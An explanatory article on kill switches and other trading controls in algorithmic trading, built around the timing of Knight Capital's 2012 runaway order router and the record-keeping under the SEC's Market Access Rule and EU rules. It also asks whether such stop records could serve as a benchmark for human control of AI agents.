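# Kill Switches in Algorithmic Trading and the Records of Their Use

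## Trading algorithms, the controls that stop them, and how a stop can be timed

A kill switch in algorithmic trading lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders in a market that have not yet traded. Regulators often call it "kill functionality". Firms that trade by computer need one because their software sends orders far faster than anyone can read them, so a mistake that would lead a human trader to make one bad trade can produce thousands in a single morning. Other controls work alongside the kill switch, some of them automatically, and many leave a record when they trigger.

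Such records could matter outside finance. Anyone who relies on a person to stop an automated system would like to know how often people do it and how long they take. Trading looks like a good place to find out, since the systems are fast and the faults are expensive. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, asked whether markets that use AI agents will need guardrails like the ones trading already has. She thought that keeping a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. If people cannot approve each action beforehand, more depends on their ability to stop a system already running. Whether the records of stops in trading could serve as a benchmark for that ability depends on what they contain, who holds them and, more basically, what counts as a stop and when timing starts.

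### Orders and the algorithms that send them

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of a share, bond, future or other instrument. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, a market order generally trades immediately at the best available price, but no particular price is guaranteed, while a limit order trades only at a stated price or better and may never trade. An exchange keeps waiting limit orders in an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. Most books rank orders by price and then by time of arrival, according to *Orders and the order book*, an explainer from the trading firm Optiver. A trade happens when a buy order and a sell order match.

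Until that match, the order is unexecuted, or "resting", and the firm that sent it can normally cancel it. Afterwards the firm owns the shares (or owes them) and can no longer cancel the order. Orders can also fill in parts. In an example from the SEC, an investor who wants 1,000 shares gets 500 at $3.00 and the other 500 at a higher price.

EU law counts trading as algorithmic when software automatically sets any individual parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, or manages the order after submission. Software that only picks the exchange an order goes to does not qualify. ESMA, the authority that coordinates the EU's national market regulators, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading is still algorithmic when a trader must approve each order before it is sent, because the software has still worked out what the order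 is. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception.

Many trading algorithms exist to break up large orders. A pension fund that tried to buy a million shares at once would drive up the price it had to pay. Execution algorithms therefore split such an order into many small ones and send them to the market over time, as SEC staff explain in a review of research on high-frequency trading (SEC, 2014). The original order is called the parent order, and the small ones are child orders. The SEC used both terms in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its case against a US broker whose software sent faulty child orders for about 45 minutes.

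An execution algorithm has to keep count of what its child orders have bought and stop when the total reaches the size of the parent order. If the count fails, the algorithm can keep sending ordinary-looking small orders indefinitely. This is dangerous because high-frequency traders place orders in "tiny fractions of a second", according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), and the SEC warned in the Knight case that such speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

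### The layers of control

An order passes several controls on its way to a trade, and people play a different part in each.

**Pre-trade controls** come first. Software applies them automatically, using limits that people set beforehand, perhaps months earlier. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6, contains the detailed EU rules for firms that trade algorithmically; the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Firms must use price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and must cap the value and size of each order and the number of messages they send. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that at many of them, an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's internal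 gateway.

Splitting a parent order into child orders complicates these checks, because each child may be small enough to pass every limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the parent order, to each child order and to the running total of the child orders, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

RTS 6 also requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has been executed. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system switches off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

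**Real-time monitoring** requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader to watch the algorithm while it trades. Their screens must show an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Staff must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", for which the European Commission set no specific time limit. As possible actions, ESMA mentions withdrawing an algorithm from a single instrument, market or client, switching it off altogether, cancelling orders, leaving the market, or using the kill functionality.

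**Kill functionality** is the emergency measure, typically triggered by a person and carried out by software. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately on every venue it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a mixture of procedures and switches, provided that "a single decision" of the firm can cancel all the orders or any subset of them. A firm could presumably also let software make that decision when a preset condition holds.

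Two firms that each log "kill switch used" may have done different things, because the term does not mean quite the same thing everywhere. *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, describes a kill switch that cancels all resting orders and also disables the platform's ability to trade. Article 12 of RTS 6 covers only the cancelling. The difference matters because a faulty algorithm left running will fill the book with orders again. RTS 6 covers shutting down the algorithm separately, under the firm's business continuity arrangements.

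An exchange can also cut off a firm's trading, which helps when the firm's own systems have failed. According to slides by the FIA, controls can sit with the trader, the broker or the exchange, and they include kill switches and "cancel on disconnect". Under cancel on disconnect, the exchange's software automatically withdraws a firm's orders when the connection drops, while an exchange-level kill switch usually requires someone's instruction. *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, lists both among the tools that exchanges and market participants had already adopted.

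**Halts** are the least selective control. A circuit breaker pauses trading in one instrument or across a whole market, typically because prices have moved by more than a preset amount. The pause is usually automatic and stops everyone, including firms whose software works properly. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to alert staff when one of its algorithms has triggered a venue's circuit breaker, so a firm may first learn of its own fault from a halt.

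None of these layers, as described, reverses a trade. A kill switch cancels orders still waiting in the book, but the firm keeps the position from trades it has already made. It must then hold that position or close it, possibly at a heavy loss and in a market that its own orders have just disturbed. The firm can therefore be in serious trouble for hours or days after stopping its algorithm. RTS 6 asks firms to plan for managing outstanding positions as well as outstanding orders, and to assess their exposure continuously after trades happen.

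### Override and bypass

From here on, "override" means that a person stops what an automated system is doing, which is the usual sense in discussions of human control over machines. Officials in this field use the word for something close to the opposite. In the ESMA briefing, a trader "overrides" a control by dismissing it so that the order goes ahead, which this section calls a bypass.

A soft block is a warning that ESMA allows traders to dismiss. A hard block is a limit that traders must not be able to get round, whether by changing the settings or by splitting the blocked order. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. In exceptional circumstances, RTS 6 allows a firm to submit an order for a specific trade despite a pre-trade block, if the risk function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it.

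A report of 300 overrides in a month could mean that a firm's staff halted something 300 times, in the ordinary sense of the word, or that its traders bypassed 300 warnings, in ESMA's usage. A quick halt is good because fewer faulty orders get out, but a quick bypass may mean that the trader did not read the warning. ESMA recommends deliberately slowing people down, for instance by making them retype the order's details. An average reaction time that combined halts and bypasses would therefore be meaningless.

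### Five moments

Timing a stop takes at least five moments, which the rest of the discussion labels as follows.

- **t0**: the algorithm sends its first faulty order.
- **t1**: the first signal of the fault becomes available to the firm, whether or not anyone looks at it.
- **t2**: a person recognises that something is wrong.
- **t3**: someone, or some piece of software, gives the stop command.
- **t4**: the last faulty order leaves the market, because it has been cancelled or has traded.

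An invented example shows how much the measured time to stop an algorithm depends on the events chosen as its start and end. A broker's algorithm has a parent order to buy 10,000 shares and sends child orders of 100 shares, five every second. The hundredth child order completes the parent, but the counter has failed and the algorithm keeps sending orders. It sends the first surplus order at 10:00:00. At 10:00:04 an alert appears on the monitoring screen, but the trader is on the phone and doesn't understand what it means until 10:01:30. She calls the risk desk, which wants to be sure that this isn't a legitimate client order. At 10:02:10 the risk manager uses a kill switch that disables the algorithm and cancels its resting orders. The exchange confirms the last cancellation at 10:02:13.

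| Interval | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| t0 to t4 | 133 seconds | How long faulty orders were in the market |
| t1 to t3 | 126 seconds | How long the firm took to act on the signal |
| t1 to t2 | 86 seconds | How long the signal went unrecognised |
| t2 to t3 | 40 seconds | How long people took to decide |
| t3 to t4 | 3 seconds | How fast the switch worked |

All five are valid measures of how long the stop took, and the longest is more than forty times the shortest. The firm that sold the kill switch would quote three seconds, while an investigator interested in the damage would quote 133. Override latency, the time from a fault or its first signal to the moment the system stops, could reasonably refer to either of the top two rows, so any figure for it needs stated start and end points.

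In those 130 seconds before the stop command, the algorithm sent 650 surplus orders for a total of 65,000 shares. Suppose 640 of them had already traded, and four of the remaining ten traded before the cancellations reached the exchange. The kill switch would then withdraw six orders, or 600 shares, and leave the broker with 64,400 unwanted shares. The table does not include the time the broker needs to sell them.

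Order logs should give t0, t3 and t4 to a fraction of a second, once someone has worked out which order was the first faulty one. The moment of recognition, t2, is harder to establish. Unless the person who recognized the problem typed a message or used a recorded phone line, an investigator has only that person's recollection.

It can also be unclear what counts as a signal. If, for example, the broker's system had written a line to a log file at 09:40 recording that the counter had not loaded, nobody might have seen it, because nobody routinely read that file. Counting that line as a signal would put t1 before t0, and the firm's time to act would be more than 22 minutes instead of 126 seconds. There is a fair case for either reading. Someone could have used the information, but large systems write many log lines, and the important one is much easier to pick out after the event.

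Automatic controls further complicate the timing of a stop. If the broker had set its throttle at 150 child orders, the software would have disabled the algorithm ten seconds after the fault began, possibly before the trader had put down the phone. The log would show a fast stop with no t2, and it would be wrong to credit that speed to a person. If the broker had put a hard block on the running total, the first surplus order would never have reached the exchange. The firm would have a record of the control triggering, but no human reaction to time.

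## Knight Capital's failure to stop its order router in 2012

The counter failure in the invented example resembles a real one at Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City. On 1 August 2012 one of Knight's systems kept trading on 212 customer orders after it had filled them, and it stopped only after about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for around a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012.

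The fullest public account is the SEC's October 2013 order against Knight's broker-dealer arm. It describes the software failure in detail but gives few times for what people did in response. Newspapers reported some of the missing times, mostly from unnamed sources.

### Retired code on the eighth server

The system at fault was SMARS, an automated router that took parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. An old SMARS function called Power Peg used a counter to stop when a parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order could still trigger it.

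In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that it could use it in another application. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards. From then on, Power Peg would have sent child orders without end if it had received an order, but Knight no longer sent it any.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing to launch its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August. Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part, and planned to finally delete Power Peg and put the new code in its place. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would send an order to the retail programme if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server still had the old code.

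SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending child orders for each parent order. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded the parent orders as complete, but that information never reached the router.

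The 212 small retail parent orders produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

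The fault also affected other traders. The SEC counted 75 stocks in which Knight made up more than 20 percent of the trading and contributed to a price move of more than five percent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for over half the volume and the price moved by more than ten percent. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that prices in the stocks where Knight built large positions moved by about four percent during the incident and took a day to return, and that large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week.

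### Warnings before and after the open

At about 8:01 a.m., an internal Knight system began sending a group of staff automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had received some retail-programme orders for trading before the open, separate from the 212, and these had run into the same missing installation. The system sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to find the fault afterwards, although they contained the name of the code responsible.

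Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before the router, in the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled orders in-house. The fault in SMARS arose after an order had passed through all of them, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders going in. It did cap each order's price at 9.5 percent from the best quoted price when the router received the parent order, but such a cap cannot catch a large number of orders at ordinary prices. The cap also did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, which is how the SEC described the 212 orders.

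People still had a chance to notice the surplus trades after they executed. When Knight's systems could not match an execution to an unfilled parent order, they put the resulting position into a holding account called the 33 Account, where the surplus trades accumulated. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position (purchases plus short sales) but had not linked it to any control that would block orders, so the account kept growing. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

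Knight added an average of nearly $2.5 million of positions every second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic stop set at $2 million would have triggered within the first second. Even at a fiftieth of that pace, it would have triggered in about 41 seconds. It is less clear that $2 million was the right level for an automatic stop, because the account also held positions from other sources, and a firm of Knight's size might have reached that limit on an ordinary morning. The SEC faulted Knight for having no automatic block tied to the capital of the firm as a whole. Such a block set at $500 million, for example, would have triggered after about three and a half minutes at the average pace.

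Knight's staff depended on PMON, a monitoring tool that showed positions after trades had happened. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. PMON did not raise alerts about the firm's exposure or display limits, so the person watching had to know that the account's limit was $2 million to realise that Knight had exceeded it. At busy times, including that morning, the tool fell behind and its reports became inaccurate. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

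In one of Knight's trading groups, certain strategies shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. Knight's order router, SMARS, had no such automatic stop, and the firm had no procedure for halting it if it malfunctioned.

Knight had not looked for this gap after an earlier loss. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to generate quotes when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with changes aimed at the system that had failed, confining it to market hours, making it stop quoting once it had traded, and adding a line to a checklist. When Knight reviewed its controls that year, it mostly listed the ones it already had and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

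### A repair that spread the fault

Knight had no supervisory procedures for a serious incident, so it relied mainly on its technology team to try to find and fix the fault while the router went on trading. Staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to two people briefed on the matter who were cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

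In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a reasonable thing to try when trouble starts on the day of an upgrade. But the older version was the faulty one, so flagged orders reaching any of those seven servers now set off Power Peg there too. If Knight's systems spread orders evenly across the eight servers, the removal raised the share of flagged orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them.

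It is hard to say how much of the damage followed from this mistake, partly because the SEC did not say when it happened. It also described the 212 orders as received before the open, yet found that the removal caused additional incoming orders to activate Power Peg. It did not explain whether the 212 include those additional orders.

Knight could have stopped the faulty orders by disconnecting its router, SMARS, from the market before finding the cause or the server responsible. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, a technician who disconnected the router would have cut off genuine customer orders on his or her own authority, on the first day of a new programme. That may explain some hesitation, although the SEC did not report whether anyone at Knight considered disconnecting the router and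 decided against it.

Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, later raised a related objection to market-level kill switches. According to IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*, he disliked them because they might shut down all of a firm's trading when only one part of it had a problem. That risk is real and gives people a reason to wait, but it applies to switches that stop much more than the faulty part. SMARS accounted for one percent or more of US share trading, against about ten percent for Knight as a whole, so a switch for the router alone would presumably have left most of the firm's business running.

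### Placing the five moments

The first faulty order, t0, came at about 9:30. *Nanex* (2012), a short post quoting the market data firm Nanex, dates the firm's first alarms to the market open. The alarms covered hundreds of symbols, and several stocks sustained more than 100 trades a second. An outside company could therefore see from market data alone that something unusual was happening, though not which firm had caused it.

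The end point, t4, is less exact. The SEC's figure of about 45 minutes puts the last faulty order at around 10:15. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the average of the previous seven days. The excess peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater. Volume then fell sharply and was near the average by 10:15. Someone may have cut off part of the flow at about 10:00, with the rest taking another quarter of an hour to stop. The volume figures cannot settle this, because they include other firms' trading and exclude the orders Knight sent to other venues.

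The time Knight took to stop depends heavily on which event counts as the first signal, t1. If it is the first e-mail, at 8:01, about 89 minutes before the first faulty order, Knight took about 134 minutes to stop. Measured from the first faulty order, it took about 45 minutes. In a typical incident, one would expect the interval from the signal to be shorter than the interval from the fault.

The e-mails can reasonably be counted as a warning because they arrived in real time and referred to the right code, and an hour and a half was probably enough time to copy a file to a server. However, the SEC did not report how many messages of this type Knight's staff received on a normal morning. The 97 e-mails should have stood out if staff usually received none, but it is easier to see why nobody looked if they were used to hundreds.

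The 134 minutes counted from the first e-mail at 8:01 mostly measure how well Knight handled its warnings. The router was not yet flooding the market at 8:01, so there was nothing to override, and a person who read that e-mail and fixed the server would have prevented the incident. The 45-minute figure better measures how long the firm left a misbehaving system running, though it includes the time people needed to notice the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do, as well as a failed repair.

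The SEC's account does not give the moment of recognition, t2. Senior staff saw positions growing at the open but could have taken this for a busy start to the day. Press accounts narrow the range of possible times. Silver-Greenberg and her co-authors reported that exchange officials and some Knight employees noticed erratic orders in the minutes after trading began and sent alarmed messages to Knight managers. Duncan Niederauer, who ran the exchange's parent company, said that it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open.

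The most precise time for when Knight learned of the problem comes from a Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). People familiar with the morning's events told the Journal that exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, and that traders and their supervisors then had difficulty finding the problem in Knight's systems. If that is right, people at Knight knew something was wrong within roughly five minutes, and searching, repairing and deciding would have taken as much as 40 minutes more. This split rests on unnamed sources, so it is much less certain than the 45-minute total.

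None of these accounts gives a time for the stop command, t3, and it is not certain who issued it. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders. The Journal's sources said that the exchange had to call several times "before deciding to shut the firm off", which suggests that the exchange made the decision. Both could be true, since the router sent orders to more than one venue, and the exchange might have blocked Knight on its own market while Knight's staff were still working on the rest. If an exchange cut Knight off, the 45 minutes would partly measure how long outsiders were prepared to wait, and not just how quickly Knight stopped its own software.

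| Event | Moment | Time | Minutes until about 10:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "Power Peg disabled" e-mail | t1, earliest reading | About 8:01 | 134 |
| First faulty orders | t0 | About 9:30 | 45 |
| Senior staff see positions building | t1, middle reading | At the open | About 45 |
| Exchange calls Knight | t1, latest reading | About 9:35 | 40 |
| Staff recognise a fault | t2 | Not published; perhaps by 9:35 | Perhaps 40 |
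| Someone gives the stop command | t3 | Not published | Unknown |
| Last faulty order | t4 | About 10:15 | 0 |

Knight's delay surprised people in the industry. David Lauer, who had recently worked as a trader at a high-speed firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that "Even just a minute or two would have been surprising to me." Others said that executives typically have a simple command that halts trading at once. These remarks show what professionals expected firms to be able to do, but nobody gave measurements of how long other firms had taken.

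The same reporters wrote that regulators planned to examine the delay between the discovery of the problem and the end of the trading, which Knight had not explained even to its own staff. Fourteen months later the SEC published its findings without a timeline of the decisions. It may well have had one, since its staff could examine Knight's order logs and e-mails. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so there was no trial in which witnesses might have recounted the morning minute by minute. The SEC had to establish that Knight's controls were inadequate to show that the firm had broken the rules, and it could do that without saying who decided what at 9:50.

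### Rates, and the cost of a minute

The router's orders produced 4 million executions in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second. The executions averaged just under 100 shares each, for a total of about 147,000 shares a second. The rate at which the router sent orders is not known. The SEC wrote in its press release that the router sent more than 4 million orders, but in its formal order it wrote of millions of child orders that produced 4 million executions. The number of orders can differ from the number of executions because an order can trade in several pieces or not trade at all.

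Knight first put its loss at $440 million, Rexrode reported the day after the incident in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012). That averages just under $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, and The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) gives the rounded figure of $10 million a minute. According to Wagner, Knight gave a final figure of $461.1 million in October, which raises the average to about $10.2 million a minute.

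That average rate does not show what each minute of delay cost, because trading was uneven. According to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, volume on the exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third, and later peaked much higher. At the average rate, stopping at 9:35 would have spared Knight 40 of the 45 minutes and saved about $410 million. The actual saving would probably have been larger, because volume was still building. The failed repair must also have changed the rate partway through, at a time that the SEC did not give.

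Knight also appears to have suffered much of the loss after the router had stopped. While the router ran, Knight's own buying pushed prices up and its own selling pushed them down, so it built positions at worse and worse prices. The loss then depended on the prices at which it could close those positions as the market returned to normal. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. On positions of $6.65 billion, prices one percent worse would have cost Knight another $66.5 million, about what it lost in an average six and a half minutes of trading. Two firms that each took 45 minutes to stop could therefore report very different losses, so a large loss does not show that a stop was slow.

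### What remained after the stop

After the router stopped, Knight was left with all its trades except those that the exchange cancelled for being priced 30 percent or more away from the price at the start of trading. The cancelled trades were in six of the 140 securities that the exchange reviewed, according to Bloomberg News. Automatic halts at the trading venues had limited some of the damage while Knight's staff were still looking for the fault. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that recently introduced circuit breakers had paused trading in individual stocks with large price swings, according to CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), a law firm's summary of her remarks.

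Knight did not have enough capital to cover the loss comfortably, and on 6 August investors paid $400 million for preferred stock convertible into most of the company. Its shares had closed at $10.33 the day before the incident and were at $2.84 two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported on the cause. Knight announced a total third-quarter loss of $764.3 million, including a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. It later combined with Getco, an electronic trading firm, to form KCG Holdings.

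Exchanges began work on their own kill switches after an SEC roundtable that October (Flanagan, 2012, *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*). A year later Knight's successor agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (Pfeifer, 2013, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*). That was less than three percent of Knight's losses on the trades. The settlement also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, firm-wide capital limits and incident response procedures, and to give the consultant's report to SEC staff. The case was the SEC's first under its market access rule, which since July 2011 had required brokers to control the risks of sending orders directly to the market.

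## The US Market Access Rule and the records it produces

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had applied to brokers for only about a year when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, partly because many orders were reaching US exchanges unchecked. A broker trades on an exchange under its own identifier, and some brokers let hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to the exchange under that identifier. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders first. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which sets out the rule and the reasons for it, the SEC cited an estimate that naked access made up 38 percent of average daily volume in US shares.

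The notice also includes a calculation of how many orders a malfunctioning algorithm could send before anyone detects the problem. At 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. That is $6 million a second, more than twice the average rate at which Knight built up its positions two years later. The SEC required brokers to use software that blocks such orders before they reach the market, rather than giving them a deadline for detecting problems, so that the damage would depend less on how fast a person reacts.

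### The blocks a broker must have

Paragraph (a) of the rule defines market access mainly as a broker's ability to trade on an exchange or a private trading venue as a member or subscriber. The definition covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers', although some firms had argued that only unfiltered customer access was dangerous enough to need a rule. Under paragraph (b), the broker must establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The SEC deliberately left the details open, so a broker that serves small investors can reasonably choose different controls from one that serves high-speed traders.

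At a minimum, paragraph (c) requires the broker's software to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold that the broker has set in advance. The software must count orders toward the threshold when the broker sends them, whether or not they later trade. A broker may split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 on each of five exchanges, but the customer then cannot use its unused limit from one exchange on another.

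The software must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size falls outside set limits or they seem to duplicate other orders. In the SEC's example, someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 instead enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. The check can apply to single orders or to orders over a short period. Checking over a period matters for faults like Knight's, in which each child order looked ordinary.

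One commenter proposed something closer to a kill switch, in which a broker would count only completed trades and, once these passed the limit, its controls would block further orders and cancel the open ones. The proposal had some merit, because some strategies trade on only a small percentage of the orders they send, so counting every order exaggerates the money at risk. The SEC kept the block on orders before they trade but let brokers discount open orders using models of how many are likely to trade, as long as they keep checking the models.

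SEC staff later rejected another way of stopping orders after the fact, "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a prohibited order go out and immediately sends a cancellation after it. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), they concluded that this does not satisfy the rule, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. The staff's answers do not bind the SEC, but brokers have good reason to follow them. A block that works as the staff require, like the hard block in the invented example, stops the order before it goes out, so there is no delay to measure.

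The rest of paragraph (c) concerns compliance with other laws. For example, brokers must block orders in a halted stock and keep unauthorised people off their trading systems. They must also ensure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades. This is the closest the rule comes to requiring people to watch algorithms as they run, but the SEC said staff need not check the reports for manipulation straight away.

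### Who holds the controls, and who signs for them

Paragraph (d) puts the financial controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC thought customers who ran the controls on their own trading would in effect be policing themselves. A broker may still use software from an independent vendor or an exchange if only the broker can adjust the settings. SEC staff also accept, with some reluctance, that the controls could run on computers at the customer's premises.

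The log entry for a blocked order could be in the broker's own systems, a vendor's, an exchange's, or on a machine in a hedge fund's office. A broker that uses several of these systems has to coordinate their limits, but the rule doesn't require it to combine the logs.

Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify that they comply and that the review took place. Some commenters wanted a more junior officer or an outside firm to sign, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive, or an equivalent officer, so that the most senior management would take responsibility. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees US brokers, lists periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. If a log does not mark these tests separately, a count of activations will overstate how often the firm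 had real trouble.

### What a broker must keep

Rule 15c3-5 does not require a kill switch. It has no provision on cancelling resting orders or disabling an algorithm, whereas EU rules explicitly require firms to be able to cancel all their orders. US brokers probably still need some way to stop trading. The SEC used the rule against Knight partly because Knight's technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty router, and a broker with no way to disconnect one would struggle to show that its controls were reasonably designed. But brokers can choose the method, and they have no standard form for recording its use.

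The rule also does not require a broker to log each triggered control or report any to the SEC. It does require the broker to keep some documents, and SEC staff expect one more.

| Document | How long the broker keeps it | What it could show about a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory procedures and a written description of the controls | Until three years after it stops using them | Which stops were available |
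| Record of each annual review | At least three years | Past triggers, if the reviewers included them |
| Chief executive's certificate | At least three years | Nothing about particular events |
| Reasons for changing a threshold after it triggered (staff guidance) | As part of its books and records | That a block triggered and someone then let more orders through |

In their guidance on changed thresholds, staff come closest to asking for an activation record. When a threshold has blocked a customer's orders, the broker may raise it if the circumstances justify doing so, and staff expect the broker to document why. The record therefore explains a decision to bypass the block and let trading continue. A broker that thinks the block was right and leaves the threshold alone has no change to explain, so these records would mostly describe blocks that people thought were mistaken. Brokers can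 be penalised for raising limits without adequate checks, as Morgan Stanley was by the SEC in 2014 after it raised a customer's limit during the trading day.

Many brokers probably log every blocked order anyway, since they need to explain rejections to customers and find faults in their own software. SEC investigators can demand those logs. But the SEC seems to have had no general count of errors when it wrote the rule. To show that errors happened "with some regularity", it cited press reports and the lists of cancelled trades that some exchanges publish on their websites.

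### Cancellations in the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a much larger set of records, kept outside the brokers' own files. The SEC proposed it in May 2010, after years in which each exchange had kept separate records, and in 2012 ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it. Regulators, but not the public, can use this central database to follow an order in US shares or listed options from the moment a broker receives it until it trades or is canceled.

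SEC Rule 613 requires the report of a cancellation to include an order identifier, the date and time, and the identity of the broker or customer who gave the instruction. Brokers report electronic events to the millisecond or finer, and manual ones to the second. From these records an investigator could usually establish t0, when the first faulty order went out, and t4, when the last one left the market, without relying on the firm's own account.

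Rule 613 does not require firms to report why they cancelled an order. A kill switch would appear as a burst of cancellations from one firm, possibly thousands within a fraction of a second, but other events look the same. Market makers, firms that continuously post prices at which they will buy and sell, may withdraw all their quotes just before an important economic announcement. An exchange's cancel-on-disconnect function also produces a burst, without anyone at the firm deciding to cancel.

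A firm's activity after a burst of cancellations may help distinguish the use of a kill switch from routine cancellation. A market maker normally starts quoting again within moments, while a firm that has disabled a faulty algorithm may send nothing from it for hours. An analyst with access to the audit trail could search for bursts followed by an unusual silence and ask the firms what happened. The search would at best produce a list of candidates, since a broken connection also causes silence.

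The method would also miss some of the worst cases. Many of the orders from Knight's router must have traded quickly, so a kill switch might have had few left to cancel. In the data, Knight's stop might look like heavy trading that ended abruptly. Orders blocked by a broker's own controls are even harder to count from outside, because they never reach an exchange.

### Merrill Lynch's limits

Enforcement cases suggest what activation records would contain if regulators collected them. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), which announced a $12.5 million settlement, erroneous orders from Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Anadarko Petroleum shares fell 99 percent on 17 May 2013 and recovered within seconds. Google shares fell nearly 3 percent in less than a second.

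SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* explains that one of the four controls Merrill relied on to comply with the rule was a maximum quantity for a single order. But for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill set the maximum at 5 million shares, more than 60 days' trading. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares. A log of these controls triggering would presumably have been almost empty through all 15 disruptions, even though Merrill's systems were sending out bad orders the whole time.

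After the SEC began its investigation, Merrill cut the 25-million-share limits to 50,000. Limits 500 times lower will probably trigger far more often, even if traders and algorithms make no more mistakes than before. Someone who compared Merrill's trigger counts across those years without knowing about the new limits could easily conclude that the firm's trading had become more error-prone.

Annual reviews did not fix the problem in time. The SEC found that Merrill had also broken the requirement for chief executive certificates in 2013 and 2014, and Robert Cohen, an SEC enforcement official, said the firm had failed to evaluate its controls adequately "despite multiple red flags". Markets Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* reported that the exchanges bringing a parallel case had found inadequate controls at various times from 14 July 2011 to October 2014. Brokers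 first had to comply with the rule on 14 July 2011.

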